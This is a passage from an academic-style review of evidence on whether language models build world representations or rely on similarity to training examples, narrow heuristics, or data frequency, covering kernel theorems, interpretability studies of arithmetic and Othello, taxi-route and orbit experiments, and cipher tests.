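Millière and Buckner describe the general form of this position, whose defenders say that models interpolate, doing well on inputs close to their training examples, but fail to extrapolate to inputs far from them. The defenders cite cases where a trivial change to a question's wording makes a model's performance collapse. The position is hard to test until someone specifies what makes two inputs close. "Kitchen" is close to "kitten" in spelling, but "kitty" is much closer in meaning. Domingos proposed a precise answer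 that applies to every network trained in the usual way.

### Every trained network as a sum over its examples

Kernel machines are an older kind of learning program that stores training examples and compares each new input with them. A function called the kernel measures how similar two inputs are, and the output is a weighted sum of these similarities. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, showed that one can write the output $y$ of a trained network for a new input $x$ in almost the same form:

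$$
y(x) = b + \sum_i a_i\,K(x, x_i)
$$

The sum runs over all training examples $x_i$, the $a_i$ are weights, and $b$ is the output of the network before training.

The proof follows a single training step. For any input, the gradient $\nabla_w y(x)$ is a list of numbers, one per network weight, that gives the rate at which the output changes as that weight increases. With step size $\epsilon$, and with $L'_i$ for the rate at which the loss changes with the output on example $i$, gradient descent (the standard training procedure) adjusts the network's weights by

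$$
\Delta w = -\epsilon \sum_i L'_i\,\nabla_w y(x_i)
$$

This also alters the output for the new input, by approximately

$$
\Delta y(x) = -\epsilon \sum_i L'_i\ \nabla_w y(x)\cdot\nabla_w y(x_i)
$$

The product of the two gradients is large when the same weights matter in the same way for both inputs, so it measures how much learning from $x_i$ changes the answer to $x$. Summing this product over all of training gives the kernel $K(x, x_i)$.

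Domingos concludes that a deep network in effect memorises its training data and compares new inputs with it. He thinks this casts doubt on the belief that deep learning works by discovering new representations. It would also explain why networks often do badly on inputs unlike their training data.

The theorem strictly holds only for infinitely small training steps. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) extended it to steps of ordinary size, with an error that depends on the squares of the step sizes. Domingos leaves open whether the theorem covers all the variants of gradient descent that developers use.

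A more serious objection is that the weights $a_i$ in Domingos's formula depend on the new input, as he concedes in a remark after the proof. In an ordinary kernel machine, the weights are fixed after training, and a new input affects the output only through its similarities to the stored examples. If we could freely choose weights that depend on the input, we could write any function in Domingos's form. We would need only one training example whose similarity to $x$ is never zero, since we could set $a_1(x) = (y(x)-b)/K(x,x_1)$. Training determines Domingos's weights, so they aren't free, but we still can't learn anything about how a network works from the form of the equation alone.

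Courtois and colleagues also find these weights hard to interpret, and they stop the proof one line earlier to avoid them:

$$
y(x) = b(x) - \sum_i \int L'_i(t)\,K_t(x, x_i)\,dt
$$

Here $L'_i(t)$ is the same for every new input, but the similarity measure $K_t$ changes during training. At each moment the network learns like a kernel machine, but the finished network is the sum of many different kernel machines.

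If training can change which inputs count as similar, it may do so by building internal states that track relevant features. The theorem therefore doesn't show that networks only memorise. For example, the modular-addition network switched from memorised answers to a general method. If the theorem covers the training method used there, the same kind of formula, with an extra term for the pressure towards small weights, describes the network both before and after the switch.

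Courtois and colleagues' own experiments give Domingos some support. On very simple problems, small networks found the exact solution, and the kernel helped explain how. On a harder problem, recovering a shape from its outline, the networks failed on images that differed too much from the training examples, as one would expect of a kernel machine.

### Lazy training and feature learning

Whether Domingos is right about representations therefore depends on how much the similarity measure changes. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach studied the extreme case, which they call lazy training, in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2019). In lazy training, the weights hardly move, so the network behaves like a kernel machine with a fixed kernel. It fits the data by combining features that its random starting weights provide.

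A tiny example shows the difference. Suppose the input is a pair of unrelated numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the correct output is 20 times the first. One network has a single middle unit, which starts out computing $4x_2$, and an output weight of 5. Its similarity measure at that point is

$$
K(x,x') = 25\,x_1x'_1 + 41\,x_2x'_2
$$

so inputs count as similar mainly if their second numbers agree. Training in very small steps changes the middle unit to $4x_1$ and brings the output weight back to 5. The coefficients in the similarity measure have then swapped places, and the first number matters more. The network has learned a feature.

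A second network has two middle units that both start at $100x_2$, with output weights of 100 and −100, so they cancel out. Training only needs to change the units to about $100x_2 + 0.1x_1$ and $100x_2 - 0.1x_1$. Their difference is $0.2x_1$, and multiplying it by 100 gives the correct output. The similarity measure stays at almost exactly $20{,}000\,x_1x'_1 + 40{,}000\,x_2x'_2$, so the irrelevant $x_2$ still counts twice as much as $x_1$. This network therefore gives the same answers as the first one without reorganising around the relevant input.

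If language models trained lazily, step 3 of the representational explanation would be false, since training would not have built the states. The evidence from small transformers is against lazy training, since training produced the circle in the modular-addition network and the readable board in Othello-GPT. Chizat and colleagues also found that standard image-recognition networks did worse when trained lazily, which suggests that lazy training isn't what makes such networks successful.

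### Tracing answers to training documents

Researchers can also ask which training documents an answer depends on. The simplest method is to search the training data for the model's exact words, but a match doesn't prove that the model retrieved them. When Morris and colleagues trained models on large enough sets of text without duplicates, the models completed training passages hardly more often than unseen ones. So the successful completions came from general knowledge of the language, even though the exact words were in the training data.

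Influence functions are a better method, and estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if one training document counted slightly more in training. Like Domingos's kernel, they compare the gradient for the answer with the gradient for the document, but they use the gradients at the end of training and correct for how the network's weights interact.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. In the larger models, the most influential passages tended to be related to the output by theme instead of by shared words, and some were in a different language. But when a training passage contained the key phrases in the opposite order, its influence fell almost to zero. This agrees with the "reversal curse" discovered by Berglund and colleagues, in which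 a model that has learned that A is B often can't say that B is A. Nguyen cites the curse as a sign that models rely too much on the statistics of their training data. Both findings favour an account based on similarity of wording, since someone who knows that A is B also knows that B is A.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They ranked documents containing 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining text by their influence on the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For mathematical questions, such as finding the slope of a line, the most influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate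 results. Documents that influenced the answer to one mathematical question also tended to influence answers to others of the same type. Many of these documents showed how to solve such problems, with a formula or code.

This is good evidence that the models did not retrieve the answers to the mathematical questions. However, the method gives only estimates, and the sample was a small part of the pretraining data, so documents containing the answers may have existed elsewhere in it. The result also doesn't show how the models used the procedures. They may have learned a general method for finding slopes, or they may have imitated worked examples line by line. The result is also compatible with the view that models rely on similarity to past examples, since two slope problems with no numbers in common are similar when compared by method of solution.

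### Is similarity representation under another name?

The last move makes the similarity account harder to refute, but also harder to distinguish from an account based on representations. Yetman argues that it was never a real alternative to one. To put "kitty" in a bucket, the translator has to compare the word's letter pairs with stored pairs, which he counts as learned representations of features of the input. If he is right, approximate retrieval is one way a representational system can work.

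This seems right by Yetman's definition, because the buckets carry information about spelling, the translator uses that information, and using it enables the translator to handle new words. But the argument doesn't refute the rival view. Everything Kambhampati and Saba claim about language models could be true, and Yetman would still count it as support for representations, because he asks only whether models use representations of some kind and leaves open whether these concern text or the wider world. The translator doesn't help show whether tracking the world explains a model's success, because it represents letter pairs and has nothing that stands for things in the world, such as cats.

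The reply does refute a stronger claim that a system working by similarity needs no internal states that stand for anything. Two disagreements remain, and evidence can settle both. The first is whether training builds the features a model uses for comparison or they were there from the start. The results from the small transformers suggest that training builds them. The second is whether these features concern wording or subject matter.

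Pairs of prompts can help test whether a model responds to wording or to the situation described. "Maria put the key in the drawer and then moved it to the shelf" has nearly the same words as "Maria put the key on the shelf and then moved it to the drawer", but the key ends up in different places. A model that compares only which words occur should treat the two alike. A model that also compares word order could pass by choosing the last place mentioned, so some prompts should mention another place after the key's final location. If a model compares situations, it should also give the same answer when the same events are described in quite different words or in French.

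The experiment on the capital of the state containing Dallas is more direct, because the researchers changed the answer without changing the prompt. The prompt resembled the training text exactly as much as before, so that resemblance can't explain the new answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku may still have retrieved the name "Sacramento" from memory, but its internal state determined which name it retrieved.

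## Could a collection of narrow rules do the work?

The internal "Texas" state in Claude 3.5 Haiku could be part of a connected model of American geography. It could also belong to one of many narrow rules, or heuristics, that usually agree with such a model. Language models do contain some heuristics. The rival explanation is that they contain little else, and that enough heuristics together look like a world model. This explanation has more experimental support than any other rival to the representational one. Researchers have found such rules inside models, and have also found successful models whose outputs don't fit any possible version of the world they were trained on.

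### How vague rules can produce an exact answer

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". It mainly studies Llama3-8B, which had no special training in arithmetic, and uses numbers that fit into a single token.

They first found the parts of the network that matter for arithmetic. When they left those parts unchanged and replaced all other activations with their averages, the correct answer kept 96% of its normal score. In the middle and later layers, about 200 units per layer (1.5%) were enough for each arithmetic operation.

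Many of these units responded to simple patterns. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even or when a number fell within a certain range.

Such rules can combine to single out one answer. Suppose a model is given "226 − 68" and three rules each add 3 to the scores of certain numbers. The first applies to numbers from 150 to 180, the second to numbers from 140 to 165, and the third to numbers ending in 8. Only 158 satisfies all three. Because a model's probabilities grow exponentially with its scores, 158 becomes about 20 times as probable as any number that satisfies only two of the rules.

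Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important units to at least one type of rule. They then switched off all the units matched to one type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on prompts where the rule applied, and fell less on other prompts. The model still answered many of the prompts correctly, as one would expect if several rules support each answer. When they instead switched off units from several of the rules that applied to a prompt, accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of units from irrelevant rules.

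These experiments show that the units matter in roughly the cases their labels suggest. But the 96% figure shows only that the selected parts are sufficient, whatever they compute. The 91% figure depends on rule types that the researchers devised after looking at the units, and a unit counted as a match if its most active prompts overlapped with the rule's by more than 60%. To show that the rules themselves produce the answers, researchers would have to replace the units with the rules and run the model again.

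The model's mistakes also complicate the account, because they don't seem to come from having too few rules. The prompts it got wrong had more relevant units on average than those it got right, but the units gave slightly less support to the correct answer.

### Do the accounts of addition conflict?

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied almost the same models and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They found that the activations for a number $a$ between 0 and 99 approximately follow the formula

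$$
h_a \approx C\left[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \ldots\right], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100
$$

where $C$ is a table of fitted constants. The formula places each number on a line and on four circles at once, a shape the researchers call a helix. On the circle with $T=10$, all numbers with the same last digit share a point. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating these circles, like the small network trained on modular addition.

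To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they replaced the activations for a number with values from the helix formula. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's score 86% as much as copying in the real activations did. A formula built from powers of $a$ raised it only 37% as much. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, so the helix formula was not flexible enough to fit anything.

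They also replaced the inputs of about 4,600 important units with values from a formula of this kind, and the model performed about 75% as well as it did with the real inputs. This is close to the replacement test that the rule account still needs. However, they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and they say rotation may be only one of several methods the models use. For multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than a general statistical summary of the activations.

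Lindsey and colleagues describe addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku as two parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the sum while the other computes its last digit, 5, and together they give 95. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* describes an addition module that also solves several small problems in parallel. For 6 + 8, it computes the sum's remainders, which are 0 when divided by 2 and 4 when divided by 5 or 10.

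These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a unit that follows a narrow rule may do so by using a circular representation. For example, the function $\cos(2\pi(s-5)/10)$ of a sum $s$ equals 1 for every sum that ends in 5 and is at most 0.81 for all others. A unit that responds only when this function exceeds 0.9 therefore follows a rule for sums ending in 5. A unit that uses both the circle of 100 and the line can respond to a range of sums.

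The circles also suggest why a model might estimate size and last digit separately. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of 100, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94. They are 36 degrees apart on the circle of 10, but 85 and 95 share the same point there. Combining a rough estimate from the first circle with a precise last digit from the second gives the full answer.

The accounts still differ on the central step. A model might form every sum with the same rotation, or different units might handle different ranges and digits. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) describes a more unified solution in a network trained specifically on arithmetic, where some of the circuits for addition also carry out subtraction. But in the general-purpose Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important units for each operation were specific to that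 operation.

### Local rules on the Othello board

Othello-GPT has an internal board that it uses to choose legal moves, but the experiments with probes didn't show how it computes the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04 et al., 2024) presents evidence that it combines many rules, each about a small part of the board. One rule is roughly that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then the discs on B4, C4 and D4 probably now belong to that player. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the error.

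The network appears to find legal moves in a similar way. Any of 1,036 patterns of discs can make a move legal. The researchers looked for units that were active exactly when one of a few patterns was present. They scored each unit on a scale where 1 means no false alarms and no missed cases. Units that scored above 0.99 covered 75% of the patterns, and units above 0.9 covered 91%.

Switching off one of these units in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5 percentage points on average. In the last layer, switching off a unit raised the probability by 15 points, so these units normally lower it. The researchers suggest that this helps the network give all legal moves equal probability, as the random training games require. Other units seemed to track the move number, which is useful because corner squares are rarely legal early in a game.

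The researchers call their report interim and can't rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm. A commenter on their post objects more basically that an exact algorithm can look like a bag of heuristics when a network carries out its steps in parallel. For example, a standard parallel circuit for adding binary numbers consists of simple yes-or-no operations, none of which looks like addition. Another reader points out that working out an Othello board move by move can take 60 steps, while Othello-GPT has only eight layers. The network therefore couldn't have learned that method, and many local checks may be close to the best it can do.

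If the heuristic account is right, the local rules compute the internal board that the later units use. That board would probably be less reliable than one computed by an exact algorithm, especially in unusual positions.

### Good directions from an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for incoherence in a model's outputs rather than for rules inside it. They trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan. Each training text contained the start and end points of a real taxi ride and a list of turns between them, such as "north, east". The models never saw a map of the city's 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street.

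The researchers trained one model only on shortest routes, another on routes that would be shortest under varying traffic, and a third on random walks through the city. All three nearly always proposed a legal next turn. When asked for directions between new pairs of places, the shortest-route model gave the shortest route 97% of the time.

The researchers argue that checking one move at a time is too easy a test. They describe a version of Connect Four with seven columns, in which players drop discs until the grid is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random names a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

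They based two harder tests on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which concerns systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. If such a system has no redundant states, then for any two states, at least one sequence of moves is possible from one but not the other. The sequence may be long, so two intersections may allow the same next turn but differ three turns later.

The compression test compares two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. Since only the current position matters, a model should allow the same continuations after both. The distinction test compares routes that lead to different states. The researchers list the shortest sequences of turns that are possible from the first state but not the second, and measure what share of them the model allows after the first route and rejects after the second. In both tests, a model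 "allows" a sequence if it gives every turn a probability above 1%.

| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest in varying traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

For the last column, the researchers gave each turn the model proposed a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal turn from which the destination was still reachable. The two models trained on shortest routes almost never recovered. Even with detours at only 1% of turns, the share of the shortest-route model's routes that were valid fell to 69%. A probe could usually identify the current intersection from that model's activations, so readable information about location was not enough for reliable navigation.

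The distinction test may be unfair to the shortest-route model, because a legal but roundabout sequence of turns should have a low probability in its training data. This objection doesn't apply to the model's compression score, because the shortest route onward from an intersection doesn't depend on how one got there.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's directions implied, adding streets to the real map only when the directions required them. The map from the random-walk model had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. When the researchers added random errors to correct directions at the same rate as the model's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the flaws in the model's map.

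However, the model with this impossible map handled detours best. It still produced valid routes 97% of the time when the researchers replaced half of its turns, so an incoherent map doesn't always make a model fragile. It may have done better than the other models because it was trained on random walks, which cover many more situations than shortest routes. But it also had about three times as many training routes as the varying-traffic model and over thirty times as many as the shortest-route model.

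On the same two tests, the Othello model trained on random games did well, and it played almost perfectly after forced moves, while the model trained on tournament games did badly. So if jylin04 and colleagues are right about how Othello-GPT works, a large collection of local rules can behave much like one coherent model.

In a third experiment, general-purpose language models solved puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues for a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different judgments about which further clues were allowed. Its compression score was 0.21, and the best model's was 0.53. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so these scores show only that a model can answer correctly without making consistent judgments.

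### Orbits without forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues later tested whether a model that predicts planets' orbits has discovered the laws behind them (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025). They trained a transformer on the coordinates of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in new systems.

Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by describing them as ellipses, but Isaac Newton explained them with a law that applied to other problems too. For a planet of mass $m$ at a distance $r$ from a sun of mass $M$, the gravitational force is

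$$
F = \frac{GMm}{r^2}
$$

where $G$ is a constant. The researchers trained their transformer further to predict this force, and then used a program to search for a formula that described its predictions. For five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m))$. A comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly led the search to Newton's law every time.

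The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the transformer saw only positions, from which it could hardly have learned the planets' masses. Dividing the force by a planet's mass gives its acceleration, $GM/r^2$, so a light planet follows almost the same path whatever its mass. But the transformer could easily have computed the distance from the coordinates, and none of the five formulas contained an inverse square of the distance either.

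The variety of the formulas is weaker evidence. A program that searches for a formula will return one even when the predictions follow no simple law, so the results don't show that the transformer contains five laws of gravity. But although the transformer predicted orbits accurately, its predictions on the new task didn't follow Newton's law.

Vafa and colleagues also tested models trained on Othello. They randomly labeled each board position 0 or 1, trained a model further on a few labeled examples, and checked its predictions for other games. A model that relies on the board should make the same prediction for two games that lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, no better than the 0.71 of one without prior Othello training.

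The models instead tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal moves. The researchers trained Mamba models, which have a different design from transformers, to output the board. These models often got squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged, so they had still recovered enough of the board to predict the next move.

This seems to conflict with the finding that linear probes can accurately recover the board from Othello-GPT. One possible explanation is that the probes read the middle layers, while the last layers need to keep only what affects the next move. Further training might then build mainly on those last layers. If so, a network can represent the board accurately without that representation helping it much to learn a new task.

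### When is a shortcut a representation?

A narrow rule may itself use a representation, although all this evidence relies on a contrast between following narrow rules and representing the world. McCoy and colleagues (2019) trained models such as BERT to predict whether one sentence follows from another. BERT tended to predict that the second sentence followed whenever it contained only words from the first. This rule gives the right answer for "The lawyer thanked the judge on Friday" and "The lawyer thanked the judge", but the wrong answer if the second sentence is "The judge thanked the lawyer".

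To follow this rule, BERT needs an internal state that carries information about which words the sentences share and that affects BERT's answer. The state could also be wrong about the shared words, so it could satisfy all three of Harding's criteria for representing word overlap. Finding that a model uses a heuristic therefore doesn't show that it lacks representations.

Yetman also requires that a representation enable robust behaviour, but he treats robustness as relative to a task and an environment, so the requirement doesn't necessarily exclude such shortcuts. A map of Toronto is still a representation even though it doesn't help anyone in Montreal. Similarly, BERT's rule is reliable for sentence pairs like those in its training data, but not for pairs that researchers designed to break it.

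This is a reasonable way to use the word "representation", but it makes the representational explanation much weaker. If the environment can be very narrow, a state that detects one pattern on four Othello squares counts as a representation, and knowing that a language model has representations barely helps us predict how it will do on new problems. It is more useful to ask whether the language model has many local representations, each tied to certain cases, or one world model whose parts work together across tasks.

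*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a forum post, defends an extreme version of the piecemeal view, claiming that "a bag of heuristics is all there is". It defines a heuristic as a simple, local function learned from the training data, and says that networks generalise by combining heuristics in new ways. But even an exact algorithm could fit this definition of a collection of heuristics, since one can break any calculation into simple steps. The hypothesis therefore has to specify how the heuristics do or don't fit together if it is to be an alternative to the idea of a coherent model.

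### What each view predicts

Suppose a city closes a bridge, and a model that gives driving directions learns of this from a few examples. If the model has one coherent map, it should change every route that used the bridge. If it has separate rules for different journeys, it will avoid the bridge only on journeys like those in the examples.

The piecemeal view therefore predicts that some small changes will cause failures and others won't, depending on which rules they break. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, list several such cases. One model could reliably calculate $(9/5)x + 32$, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not $(7/5)x + 31$. Others could write programs that number items from 0 but failed when the numbering started at 1. Ludwig and colleagues call the evidence for world models "at best mixed". Their assessment isn't independent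 of the taxi and orbit studies, because Mullainathan and Rambachan worked on both of those studies. Such failures also aren't conclusive, because a model with a coherent representation may still use it badly.

The two views also differ on what further training does. A coherent method should eventually replace narrow rules if it predicts better or needs smaller weights, as happened when the modular-addition network lost its memorised answers. On the piecemeal view, training mostly adds and adjusts rules, so performance improves gradually and rare cases improve last.

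For arithmetic, the available evidence favours gradual change. Nikankin and colleagues examined versions of Pythia-6.9B from 23,000 training steps, when it first did arithmetic well, to 143,000. The final rules appeared gradually, and those already present at a given stage accounted on average for 79% of the rules' contribution to accuracy. Switching off relevant rules badly damaged the answers at every stage, and they found no sign that a different method had taken over. Larger models can depend on such rules too, as switching them off also hurt the version of Llama3 with 70 billion weights.

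A model with enough narrow rules can come arbitrarily close to a coherent one on familiar problems, so scale alone can't settle the dispute. Problems outside the range of training are more informative. A method that adds digit by digit and carries works for numbers of any length, whereas a rule for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with ten-digit numbers. But models that break long numbers into several tokens need extra steps to combine them, so a failure on long numbers might have another cause.

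### Training for consistency

If next-token prediction favors rules that only suffice to predict the next token, a different training goal might produce more coherent models. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict several future tokens at once. Two routes that meet at the same intersection can continue in the same ways, so this goal should make the model's activations for them more similar.

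Training a model to predict more than one step ahead can also create connections that don't exist. In a tiny example, the training data contained two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. A model that learned to predict two steps ahead gave more weight to a step from A to D, which never occurred, because both C and D lead to E. The researchers call these illegal shortcuts structural hallucinations.

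Their remedy adds two penalties to the usual loss on the predicted tokens:

$$
\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{tokens}} + 0.1\,\text{loss}_{\text{states}} + 0.1\,\text{loss}_{\text{anchor}}
$$

For the states penalty, the model also predicts its own later activations, and the penalty grows with the difference between the predicted and actual activations. This discourages the model from skipping intermediate steps. The anchor penalty keeps each prediction close to the model's embedding of the token that actually comes next at that point.

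On small street networks, Zhong and colleagues compared the activations for journeys with the same goal and the same next position, using a similarity score where 1 means the activations point in the same direction. The score was 0.22 with ordinary next-token training, 0.32 when the model predicted four tokens at once, and 0.38 with the added penalties. Unrelated journeys never scored above 0.06. The researchers also report fewer illegal shortcuts and greater robustness to disruption, including on the Manhattan taxi data.

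The model could score 0.38 even if it no longer confused most intersections, because its activations may also record the route it took. This extra information does no harm if the model doesn't use it to choose the next turn. A higher score wouldn't guarantee a correct map either, because the states penalty only makes the model self-consistent. The model still has to learn where the streets are from the tokens in the training routes.

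## Do the training goal and the data explain success without looking inside?

Zhong and colleagues made street models more consistent by changing their training goal, and the taxi model trained on random walks handled detours that the other taxi models could not. We can describe both differences without mentioning internal states. Some researchers therefore explain what models do by their training goal and data, and some philosophers hold that beliefs are patterns in behaviour. Others argue that a network can have an ability without a separate state that represents what the ability is about. These accounts challenge the idea that an explanation of success has to mention representations, but none of them proposes a rival mechanism, such as a look-up table.

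### Ciphers that GPT-4 could and couldn't read

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reasons from the problem that a language model is trained to solve. Biologists often reason this way about animals. Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them again months later. From this, biologists can predict that it has a good memory for places without examining its brain. In tests, it does better than scrub jays, which depend much less on buried seeds.

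Language models are trained mainly to predict the next word of internet text. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that models would do better when the task is common in such text and when the correct answer is a probable piece of text. They expected this even for tasks with a single correct answer, where probability shouldn't matter.

The main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". A person who can decode shifts of 1 and 3 can also decode a shift of 2. GPT-4 correctly decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It also decoded about half of those with a shift of 13, which people use in online forums to hide spoilers. For every other shift, its accuracy was below 3%. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 were the most common in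 a large collection of web text.

Other tasks followed the same pattern:

| Common task | GPT-4's accuracy | Rare task | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Convert a sentence to Pig Latin | 39% | Convert it to an invented variant | 13% |
| Calculate $(9/5)x + 32$ (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Calculate $(7/5)x + 31$ | 0% |

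To test whether sorting in reverse is simply harder, the researchers also asked GPT-4 to sort numbers. Alphabetical order appeared in the web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order appeared about equally often. GPT-4's accuracy was 82% for ascending numbers and 80% for descending ones, so the gap in accuracy appeared only where the frequencies differed.

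The probability of the answer mattered too. With the shift fixed at 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences from a news site, but only 13% when the researchers had replaced some of the words with unlikely ones and shuffled the result. In one sentence, it turned the odd name "Annathon" into "Annabeth". *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar result for counting letters. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but 17% when it was 29, which is less common in text.

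Bayes' rule shows why this might happen:

$$
P(\text{answer} \mid \text{message}) \propto P(\text{message} \mid \text{answer})\;P(\text{answer})
$$

In a cipher, the first factor on the right is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other answer, so the second factor should make no difference. But a trained network's estimates are unlikely to be that exact. Suppose that, by the network's estimates, the coded message fits "Annathon" 100 times better than "Annabeth", but "Annabeth" is 1,000 times more common. The odds are then 10 to 1 in favour of "Annabeth", which is the wrong name.

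The peer-reviewed version of the study, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), found these effects in five models, including Claude 3 and Llama 3.

### Training for reasoning

Later training can change this pattern without removing it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

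The gap between common and rare tasks, however, had almost disappeared. For example, o1-preview formed acronyms from first letters correctly 100% of the time and from second letters 99.9% of the time, though it wrote far more intermediate tokens for the second-letter ones. The gap returned on harder versions of the tasks, such as sorting words that all began with "i".

McCoy and colleagues see these results as support for their approach, since training for reasoning should help and training on text should leave traces. This is plausible, but almost any mix of improvement and remaining weakness would fit it. To make a sharper prediction, they would have to say in advance how much each stage of training should matter.

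All the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current models make such mistakes. Even for older models, low accuracy doesn't mean they lacked the ability. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a method for generating better instructions and found that it helped most with uncommon shifts. The instructions may have helped by explaining what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. However, GPT-4o became worse at a shift of 10. These results are consistent with the claim by McCoy and colleagues, which is only that some tasks are harder for models than others, not that models can't do them.

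### Tracing abilities to the data

Researchers sometimes call an ability "emergent" if it appears in a model that nobody trained for it specifically. Millière and Buckner report Rogers's (2024) objection that one can often trace such abilities to features of the training data. This explanation works well for ciphers. GPT-4's skill with ciphers that shift each letter by 3 places is less surprising given that Julius Caesar used that shift and many explanations of ciphers follow his example.

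Tracing an ability to the training data is more convincing when researchers measure frequencies first and predict the results than when they search for a source afterwards, because trillions of words will contain something relevant to almost any ability. Frequency doesn't fully explain even the cipher results. A shift of 13 was by far the most common in the web text, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have differed from their sample, but outsiders can't check this.

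The data also don't determine what a model learned from them. After seeing many examples of a shift of 3, a model might have memorised the coded forms of common words, or it might have learned to move each letter back three places. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found evidence of memorisation in GPT-4o. Models usually decoded the first character of a text more accurately than the second and third. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed steady only when the shift was 3 and the text consisted of English words, as one would expect if it had memorised whole words with their coded forms.

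The modular-addition network is an even clearer case, because it switched from memorised answers to a general method while its goal and training examples stayed the same. The goal and the data can help explain why it ended up with a good method, but we can't use them to tell which method it was using at a given moment.

### The redescription fallacy and Marr's levels

Shanahan (2022) argued that a basic language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reject this argument, which is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Saying that a model predicts tokens describes the task it performs well but doesn't explain how it does so, just as saying that a chess champion wins games doesn't explain how she wins them.

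McCoy and colleagues come close to this fallacy when they recommend viewing a model that solves mathematics problems as a next-word predictor that people are using for mathematics. But their argument doesn't depend on it. They claim that a network's behaviour should resemble that of a system that computes the two factors in Bayes' rule, and they say explicitly that the network itself may not compute them.

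They place their analysis at the first of three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished in 1982. Ku and colleagues apply all three to language models:

- At the computational level, we ask what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution would be.
- At the algorithmic level, we ask which representations and steps it uses to approximate that solution.
- At the implementation level, we ask how its physical parts carry out those steps. For a language model, Ku and colleagues take these parts to be its weights and units.

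For example, aerodynamics explains what any bird has to achieve to fly, but some birds mainly flap and others soar. Someone who knows aerodynamics still has to watch a bird to find out which it does.

The representational explanation is at the algorithmic level, so it and the account in *Embers of Autoregression* can both be true. From the training goal and the data, we can predict that GPT-4 will do worse on a cipher with a shift of 2 than on one with a shift of 3. We couldn't predict this just from knowing that it has an internal state for the size of the shift. But the training goal and the data can't explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento when researchers replaced its "Texas" state with "California", because the training and the prompt stayed the same.

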